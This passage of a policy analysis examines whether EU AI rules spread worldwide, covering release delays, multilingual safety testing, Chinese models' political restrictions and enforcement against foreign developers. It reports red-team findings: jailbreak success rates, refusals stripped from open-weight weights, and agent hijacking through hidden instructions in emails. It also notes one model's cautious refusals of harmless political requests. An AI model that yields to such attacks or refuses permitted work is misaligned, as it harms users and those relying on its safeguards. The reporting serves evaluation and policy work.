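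C can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers outside the EU may take EU compliance as a sign of quality. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI companies can't create enough trust on their own, so regulation partly serves them. For example, a bank in Nairobi might well pay more for the version that European regulators supervise.

### Which duties should spread

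If the model is right, development rules should spread more readily than use rules. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of split "early forking", in which a company changes something fundamental at the start of development and then maintains two sets of technology in parallel. Rules about training often require this, while rules about how a hospital or employer uses the finished AI model rarely do, because the customer can follow different procedures in different countries.

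*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models. Most companies assemble their products from models built by a few large developers. A small firm can't produce a European edition of a model it rents, and the large developer might also find two editions too expensive. By contrast, Almada and Radu expect the Act's bans on certain uses to have little effect elsewhere through the market, since a company can stop selling the banned system in the EU and keep selling it where it is legal.

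Developers can meet some development duties without changing how they train a model. If a developer meets a duty by retraining the weights, keeping a separate version for other countries is expensive. If it uses a filter on its hosting service instead, it can switch the filter off for some countries almost as easily as it can switch off a label. When every market uses the same weights, a developer can't protect them from theft in only some countries, because a thief who copies them can run them anywhere. Test findings are nearly as hard to limit to one market. A developer that learns its model helps people design toxins knows this wherever it sells the model, though the law may require it to act in only one country.

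Developers may still hesitate to protect only Europeans. If someone in Kenya used the model to do what the European filter would have blocked, the company would have to explain why it had left the filter off there. The risk of that embarrassment adds to D, but nobody has measured how much.

Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings, found that the type of product matters as much as the type of duty. He expected a clear Brussels effect for AI inside regulated goods such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because manufacturers prefer a single production line. He expected much less of one for software that ranks job applicants. Developers often build separate hiring models for different countries and languages anyway, and human oversight costs money each time a customer uses the system, so they would probably follow the EU's rules only for systems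 used in Europe. LinkedIn, however, would find it hard to follow separate rules for Europeans because its recruitment tools learn from a single worldwide network of users, even though hiring is a use of AI rather than part of its development.

Engler also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot. This prediction and the labelling example both fit the model, although they seem to conflict. Showing a short notice on a website abroad costs almost nothing, so C is tiny and even a cheap split isn't worthwhile. Companies often already produce phone apps country by country, so for apps D is close to zero as well, and Engler thought the notice might appear only in Europe. When splitting is cheap, companies may therefore still sell one version everywhere, but they will split as soon as customers abroad object to the rule.

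### Models that arrived late or not at all

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy when he co-wrote the 2022 paper, has studied how often companies keep models out of Europe. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared releases in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

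Of 375 releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases, which seems to include a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

The companies seldom kept their best models out of the UK or the EU for long. People in the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it led the index, but programmers there could use it through the API immediately. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the UK or the EU. This supports Bradford's view that companies rarely give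 up the European market.

The causes of the delays fit the prediction less well. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Companies sold these models elsewhere first and made Europeans wait, sometimes indefinitely. The prediction implies that they should have applied the European standard everywhere, because a limit on training data applies at the earliest stage of development and should make separate versions expensive.

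This fits the model if C was also large. Removing disputed personal data from training might have made the product worse for every customer, and training a second model for Europe would have been expensive. Waiting for European regulators to explain what they would accept may have been cheaper than either. A high D therefore doesn't ensure that the stricter version spreads, because it can also keep the company out of the regulated market. During such a delay, people in Nairobi may already be using the product without any of the changes the company later makes for Europe.

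Image, audio and live video features faced greater barriers than text. For example, OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, but *Fortune* (2025) reported in January that people in the EU and UK still couldn't use it. *Fortune* attributed the delay to Europe's laws, but the delay alone doesn't show which law mattered or whether OpenAI changed anything before a European launch.

The EU had more delays than the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, companies were responding to uncertainty as well as to the text of the law. Meta had the highest delay rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. This may be because Meta gave away the weights of many of its models, and a company that earns little directly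 from a release has less to lose by skipping a market.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' own caution on this point. Companies have been readier to blame the Act, which Euronews (2026) lists among the reasons they most commonly give for late launches, along with data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms. But they have an interest in blaming laws they would like to change. GovAI also had to rely on public sources, and its study hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

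The study's main limitation for the claim about worldwide safety is that it records when a model arrived, not which safeguards it had. A model released on the same day in Paris and Boston could have different filters in the two cities. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, reports that some companies have responded to EU rules by redesigning only their services for EU customers or making Europe-specific versions. A direct test would send the same dangerous requests to the same hosted model from several countries and compare the refusals. GovAI didn't attempt this, so its finding that 89% of releases reached the EU on time doesn't show how many were sold in a single version.

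### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, analysed what companies say about how they use and govern AI. The analysis covered 2,973 companies, and 47% of those citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad. The data come from public disclosures and a survey of companies in 11 sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

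Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those referred to the Act. Of these roughly 205 companies, 47%, or about 96, were based outside the EU. Those 96 were 3% of the whole sample, and about 34 of them (35%) were American.

Many of the companies citing the Act may also be legally required to follow it. Hajdari writes that nearly half of them have no such obligation, but the same article explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. A software company in Seattle with customers in Munich can therefore have duties under the Act. Its citation would be evidence of a Brussels effect only if it applied the same practices to customers in Mexico, and the headline figure doesn't separate companies that do this from those that don't.

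A company can cite the EU AI Act without changing its product. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it in practice. Thomson Reuters, describing a report from the same data project, says 72% of companies carry out no AI impact assessments. Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but this may only mean that careful companies are more likely to cite it.

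The few frontier developers in the report are better evidence. The report found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice to keep their access to the European market. Much of the world uses these companies' models, so a change in how they train or test them could affect more people than a hundred corporate policies. But aligning with parts of the code could mean as little as writing down existing practices.

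The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. If a company posts its summary online, a researcher in Nairobi can read it as easily as one in Brussels, so this duty should help people outside the EU almost as much as those inside it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found, four months after the duty began, that OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral had released major models in the EU without any meaningful summary. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found more summaries to assess, but some were vague. Google, for example, published single documents for whole families of models, even though it had trained the models in them in significantly different ways, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family.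 People outside the EU benefit only from what companies actually do in response to the law, which may be much less than its text requires.

### Governments that copy the rules

If other governments copied the EU's rules, their people would depend less on companies' choices. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen. A government may use the EU's law as a blueprint, or the EU may promote its approach in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for similar rules in their home countries. The EU can also use trade conditions and other economic pressure.

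The precedents are mixed. China's 2021 data protection law has protections against private companies similar to the EU's, and Crum cites the influence of European data law on California and Brazil. But copying a law doesn't ensure that it has much effect. More than a dozen countries adopted the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, even though, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out, it had led to little significant litigation in the EU itself.

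Fewer countries have imitated the AI Act than its supporters hoped. CEPA, a Washington think tank, named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's approach, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as an example of a country emulating the law. None of the three is home to a leading frontier developer, so even close copies of the Act would mainly affect companies based elsewhere.

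Mok (2025) argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the conditions that helped European privacy law spread have weakened. Many governments now want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and the United States and China treat AI as a contest in which subsidies and export controls matter more than access to European consumers. This is a strong objection to de jure spread, because a government trying to build a national champion has little reason to adopt another power's rules. It is a weaker objection to de facto spread, because a country that wants a domestic model may still not have one that people prefer to ChatGPT.

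Crum suggests that "experimentalist governance" may describe the situation better than a Brussels effect. Under this theory, governments facing an uncertain problem try different approaches, watch one another and borrow what seems to work. The AI Act fits this pattern because many of its provisions are procedural and leave the details for later. Crum wrote in August 2025 that it was too early to test either theory with evidence.

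Copying has gone furthest among American states, with New York and Illinois adopting most of California's frontier AI law. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that California's AI rules might influence federal ones, but the federal government has not yet followed with a binding law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills, international rules and companies' own frameworks broadly agree, though not on key definitions or scope. It attributes the agreement to governments and companies influencing each other. This makes it hard to credit any one jurisdiction with a practice, since a developer may have invented it.

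### What companies and governments would be exporting

Almada and Radu accept that parts of the AI Act will probably spread, and they worry about the consequences. The EU wrote the Act as product safety law, partly because its treaties give it broad powers over the single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might crush a hand, but badly for harm to rights that is hard to quantify, or for many small intrusions that are serious only when added together.

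They expect problems to arise because people infer too much from compliance. If a product meets a European standard known for its strictness, buyers and officials elsewhere may assume that it also protects privacy, equality and democratic rights, and developers may pay less attention to whatever the standard omits. Countries with few technical experts may copy the Act because of the same reputation. In the worst case, a widely adopted but incomplete rule would leave people less protected than a mix of different national rules would.

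Other governments can avoid much of this. Almada and Radu acknowledge that most aren't subject to the limits on the EU's powers and can add their own rights laws, including rules on how employers and public agencies use AI. The warning also applies less to the dangers at the centre of frontier regulation. Help with a biological weapon is a severe, identifiable hazard of the kind product safety law can address, and a model that refuses to give it is safer in any country. But even if the Act's template spreads to Kenya, a job applicant there could have no remedy when an AI system certified as compliant unfairly rejects them.

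The same mechanism would spread a bad training rule as efficiently as a good one. Suppose a government made its developers train models to avoid criticising it. If a second model for foreign users would cost a company more than the sales it would lose abroad without one, those users would get the evasive answers too. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that China's rules would spread much through foreign companies, because those companies often make separate products for the Chinese market, but they thought Chinese exports might carry some of the rules abroad.

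In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which leaves companies with fewer EU requirements to apply worldwide for now. AI Central reports that the deadlines moved to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products because the technical standards weren't ready. These products include medical devices and machinery, where Engler and Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to have the most influence abroad. Manufacturers that were planning a single worldwide version now have less reason to build it early, and those that had already paid to comply may wait longer before the next deadline. Bradford had predicted in general terms that the main limits on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU.

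The postponement did not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which became enforceable in August 2026. Researchers can therefore start looking for effects of those duties outside Europe, but they can't fairly compare them with the rules for hiring systems until at least 2028.

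## Whether a model made safe in one country stays safe in another

A developer might make its model safer to comply with a law at home, then sell the same version everywhere. The claim's third condition is that this version stays safe in other countries, where people use it in other languages, under other laws and for other tasks. That depends partly on where the developer put the safeguards, because some work only while the developer is running the model.

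### Where the safeguards are

A developer can build safety into the weights in two ways. It can leave material out of the training data, such as papers on making a virus more contagious, so that the model learns less about the subject. Or it can train the model to refuse requests about the subject, though the model usually still has the knowledge. The developer's other safeguards are in the hosting service, where the filters are often separate programs that scan requests and answers, and in the company itself.

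| Place | What a user of the hosted service abroad gets | What is left after someone downloads and alters the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained refusals, and any gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge | Possibly no refusals; gaps in knowledge are harder to fill, but further training can fill some |
| Hosting service | Filters, account checks and monitoring, if the company runs them for that country and they work in its languages | Nothing, unless the new host adds its own |
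| Company | Secure servers, investigation of incidents, and repairs that reach every user | Newer versions that people may choose to install; the company can't recall old copies |

If a developer finds that its model gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug, it can correct the hosted version for everyone within days. But a clinic that runs a downloaded copy on its own computer will keep getting the wrong dose until someone installs a newer version.

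People can remove trained refusals from open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, withstood cleverly worded prompts. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards do on such tests. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

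Testers should also report who hosted the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and noted that the developer's service might behave differently. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) concludes that testers should attribute a refusal to the combination of the model and the route used to access it, because an intermediary can hide a developer's filter.

### Safety in other languages

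According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a handful of widely used ones. A model may therefore learn enough Hausa in pre-training to answer a dangerous question in Hausa without learning to refuse it reliably.

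*The Language Barrier* (2024) measured how often Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to malicious prompts in different languages. Before safety training, the rate was 77.4% in five languages with plenty of training text, including English and Chinese, and 80.4% in five with much less (Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu). In the version that Meta had trained for chat, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The training had cut harmful answers by 42 percentage points in the first group but only 23 in the second.

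In 2025, several AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) ran a joint test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

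The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages were tested with only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. A third AI model graded the answers and human annotators checked them, and the human verdict prevailed when the two disagreed.

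On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every other language were within roughly 10–15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, answers in English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in one category, so the choice of model could matter more to a Kenyan user than the choice of language.

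The grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A developer that relies on automatic grading could therefore overestimate how safe its model is in languages its staff don't read.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They ran the test once in each language, with few annotators and only two models, both from 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also criticizes how the institutes divided the work. Kenya's team annotated and analyzed the Kiswahili answers, but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The work gave Kenya a useful result about two models, but may not have prepared its team to test others.

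A larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that English is not always the safest language. It covers 1.9 million responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages, including English and Javanese. It tested 61 configurations, many of them the same model with a different setting for randomness. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

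GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that Grok's misunderstanding of the other languages explained very little of the difference. Since the 61 configurations came from only 16 underlying models, the greater vulnerability in English probably reflects how a few companies train their models more than any general rule about languages.

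Zhang and colleagues also separated the possible causes of an unsafe answer, using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and prompts as exam questions:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's basic difficulty is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The number α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

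As an invented example, if a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If γ is 0.5 and τ is 1 in Swahili, and δ is still zero, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A large γ would suggest that the model needs more safety training in Swahili generally, while a large τ points to one idea that the model handles badly in Swahili. In the study, prompts with a high τ clustered in less-resourced languages and in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

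*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an earlier survey of nearly 300 publications, which found that safety research in other languages lags behind research in English and that the gap is growing. The 2026 paper also criticises previous surveys for treating African languages as part of a generic "low-resource" category. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum adds that nobody yet knows whether failures outside English come mainly from the models or from the filters around them, so testers need to check each separately.

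Ordinary users are affected by how a model behaves in the languages they speak. But a criminal can use any language the model understands, so the risk of cross-border harm depends more on the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest. For example, someone could exploit weak safeguards in Javanese to harm people in Ohio.

### Safety in other settings

A model can also work less well for people missing from its training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* claims that cancer-detection algorithms trained on data from rich countries continue to misdiagnose patients across the Global South because the data left out darker skin tones and some disease profiles. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens.

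A home-country test can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose a system detects 90% of skin cancers in lighter skin and 60% in darker skin. If 95% of the cancers in the test come from lighter-skinned patients, the developer could honestly report that the system detects 88.5% overall, which looks reliable. In a country where 95% of the cancers come from darker-skinned patients, the same system would detect 61.5%.

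Even a system that works equally well on everyone can mislead doctors in a new place. For example, a system might detect 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 90, so half the alarms would be right. In a clinic where 10 of every 1,000 have it, the system would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 8% of the alarms would be right. A doctor who had learned to trust the alarms in the first clinic would treat many healthy people in the second.

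People with local knowledge can find faults that foreign testers wouldn't think to look for. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the participants got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) adds that more attempts to elicit them succeeded in the regional languages than in English, though this count also depends on how hard people tried in each language. Hu, Hee and colleagues tested models for toxic content in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), and found critical gaps in the models' safeguards.

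The right answer can also depend on local law. In the joint test, Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and its annotators judged answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so helping would have been legal there. Eliot died in 1965, so his work stays protected until the end of 2035 in the EU, where copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

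The country where a model is used can matter even for catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an answer about biology that seems low-risk in one country could meaningfully help an attacker in another that has weak controls on biological materials. The same information is less dangerous in the first country because the attacker still can't get the ingredients.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

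These examples support the view that safety depends on the whole system, including the model, its users, their work and the protections around them. A model that finds flaws in computer code is useful to the company that owns the code but dangerous when an intruder uses it. The model may receive the same request from both and have no way to tell them apart.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests whose malicious purpose was explicit. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. Many legitimate security researchers do this work. If the developer had trained the model to refuse all of it, the model would have become safer but less useful.

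Even if safety depends on the whole system, regulating hospitals and banks instead of developers may not make AI safer. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article, describes a mathematical model that suggests this and was written by one of the researchers behind the model. In the model, a developer and a company that adapts its AI for a particular market each decide how much to spend on safety. If a weak rule binds only the second company, the developer may cut its spending by more than the second company adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. Well-chosen requirements on both can improve safety and sometimes profits.

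The result is theoretical, and "weak" means a requirement no stricter than what the companies would have done anyway. The danger is also less clear for small countries. If only Kenya had such a rule, a developer would have little reason to cut safety spending on a model it sells worldwide.

Some dangerous capabilities can be limited at source, which makes it matter much less where a model is used. If a model can't design a working cyberattack, nobody in any country can use it for one. In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it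 in an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3's limits probably resulted from weaker abilities rather than a rule, and it still completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. But a rule could produce similar limits by making developers leave out some training data or withhold a model. Those limits would also apply to people defending hospitals and power stations. So limiting a capability in these ways makes most sense when it is rare and far more useful to attackers than to everyone else, as with designing a biological weapon. It makes little sense for giving medical advice or ranking job applicants, which are useful but become harmful when the answers are wrong or unfair.

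### When countries disagree about what is safe

So far, "safe" has mostly meant the same thing in both countries. But some of the political restrictions China's rules impose remain when people use Chinese models abroad. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese companies apply these restrictions in training and through filters on their services. Someone who downloads a model avoids the filters but may still get the answers it was trained to give.

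In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The trade site iHLS says this part of the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

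The language gap was wider in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested with a larger set of questions in November 2025. Its answers matched, on average, about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish speaker in Lima would therefore see few of these talking points, while a Chinese speaker in Malaysia would get much the same answers as someone in Beijing. These figures aren't comparable with the DeepSeek ones because CAISI had changed the questions.

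CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is China's main rival in AI, so the agency's findings on Chinese models may be biased. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has its own political agenda. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

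Independent researchers have found similar political restrictions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily 19 models would help with political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of claims critical of China, although those claims appear in mainstream Western news and human rights reports. The drop was below 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models often deflect a political question without openly refusing it, which a test that counted only refusals would miss. They did so in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

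CAISI's findings on ordinary security are harder to generalise. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Yet Zhang and colleagues, using different prompts and a different version of DeepSeek, found that it gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time, one of the lowest rates in their study. Both results can be right, but a government that saw only one would get a misleading picture. Chinese models also vary. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than other open-weight models to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent by hiding malicious instructions in an email or document.

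Researchers disagree about how easily political restrictions pass from one model to another. Companies often use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites evidence that the restrictions in DeepSeek R1 carry over to models distilled from it. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment by the American company CTGT in which the restrictions in DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't carry over. V4 Flash said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model said there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and can't explain the result. Semafor also points out that if people can remove censorship this easily, they can remove other safeguards too.

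The effect may be small for most users. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Chinese models refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts to answer questions about company reports, or 0.08%. But three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An analyst who covers Chinese companies would meet such refusals far more often than 0.08% of the time.

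Many people could still be affected. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen more than 3 billion times, and that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. American officials also worry about hidden backdoors that would steal users' data, but Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of them.

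Chinese regulators would count a deflected answer about Tiananmen Square as a success, while most people elsewhere would call it a fault. More testing can't settle whether such an answer is safe. American companies also build their own ideas of caution into the models they export. *InfoOps Bench* found that Claude Opus 5 complied with requests about only 70% of the harmless political claims, and attributed this to a general caution about politics. A country that accepts another country's safety test also accepts some of that country's judgments about what a model should say.

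### Which test results carry over

A test done in a model's home country is good evidence abroad when it measures the most the model can do. If skilled testers, with the filters switched off, can't get a model to produce a working cyberattack, people in other countries probably can't either, even if they download the weights and remove the refusals. The main exception is knowledge that exists mostly in another language. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing only in English may underestimate what a model can reveal in the other language.

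Inspections of the developer also benefit people in every other country, at least for hosted models. An inspector at the developer's offices can check whether it protects its weights from theft and contains the AI agents it is testing.

The results of refusal tests in one country apply only partly in another. If a hosted model refuses to help plan a robbery in English, it will probably refuse in French, but testers should confirm this in each important language and with the filters that local users get. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing in the highest-priority languages, basic testing in additional languages, and a minimum standard for the rest. For open-weight models, a good result on the original is weak evidence that altered copies will also refuse.

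Models need to be tested locally for medical errors, biased hiring, local stereotypes, wrong legal advice and distorted political information. Rules on developers can require companies to disclose what data they trained on and which groups they tested, but can't supply data that nobody has collected or decide how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for faster diagnosis. A hospital in Nairobi would have to test the system on its own patients' scans, with doctors who can check the answers, to learn how often it is wrong there.

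## Enforcing a national law against a developer in another country

Suppose the hospital in Nairobi finds a fault that only the model's American developer can repair. To make the developer retrain the model, Kenya would need a law that covers foreign companies and a way to enforce it. Passing the law is easier than enforcing it. A parliament can declare that its rules apply to anyone in the world, but a company in San Francisco may ignore them unless it has something to lose in Kenya.

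### What connects a foreign company to a country's law

An extraterritorial rule binds companies established outside the country that made it. Lawmakers usually justify such a rule by pointing to a connection between the company and their own country. The company may sell its product there, people there may use what the product generates, or the product may foreseeably harm them.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The provider doesn't have to charge money, so a Chinese company that offers free weights to European businesses can have duties under the Act. The article also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system if people use its output in the EU. A recruitment agency in Nairobi that uses AI to rank candidates for a job in Lyon could therefore have duties, even if it has no office in Europe.

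However, the output test does little to regulate frontier development, because it applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as the agency's ranking software. The duties to test a frontier model and protect it from theft depend on whether the provider has placed the model itself on the EU market.

Caputo and colleagues suggest a different test for the frontier AI bill that the UK government was preparing in 2024. Their clause would apply the law to a foreign developer if its AI threatened "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. It would cover a developer with no British customers if, say, criminals could foreseeably use its model to shut down British power stations. This clause suits cross-border harm much better than the EU's sale test, which mainly helps make models safe for the people who use them.

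But almost any frontier model could foreseeably do serious harm in almost any country. If every government adopted the clause, each developer would answer to nearly 200 regulators, most of which could not enforce the clause against it. Caputo and colleagues want the UK to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and to reserve the direct power for emergencies.

They also recommend methods that require no legal power abroad. One is a "London Effect", in which companies follow British rules elsewhere for the same commercial reasons that drive the Brussels effect. The UK could also set an example of good practice, and could offer free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who might otherwise avoid regulators. These methods work on developers who want British customers or a trustworthy test result. They would do little about developers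 who want neither, for whom the harm clause would matter most.

### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine their providers. In an ordinary case the Commission would use them roughly in this order:

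1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission asks the provider for documents showing that it has met its duties, and sets a deadline.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider has to give them access.
3. **Corrective measure (Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, for example by retraining the model.
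4. **Market restriction (also Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it.
5. **Fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to leave a fine until last. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with almost no revenue, therefore risks a fine of up to €15 million.

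By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

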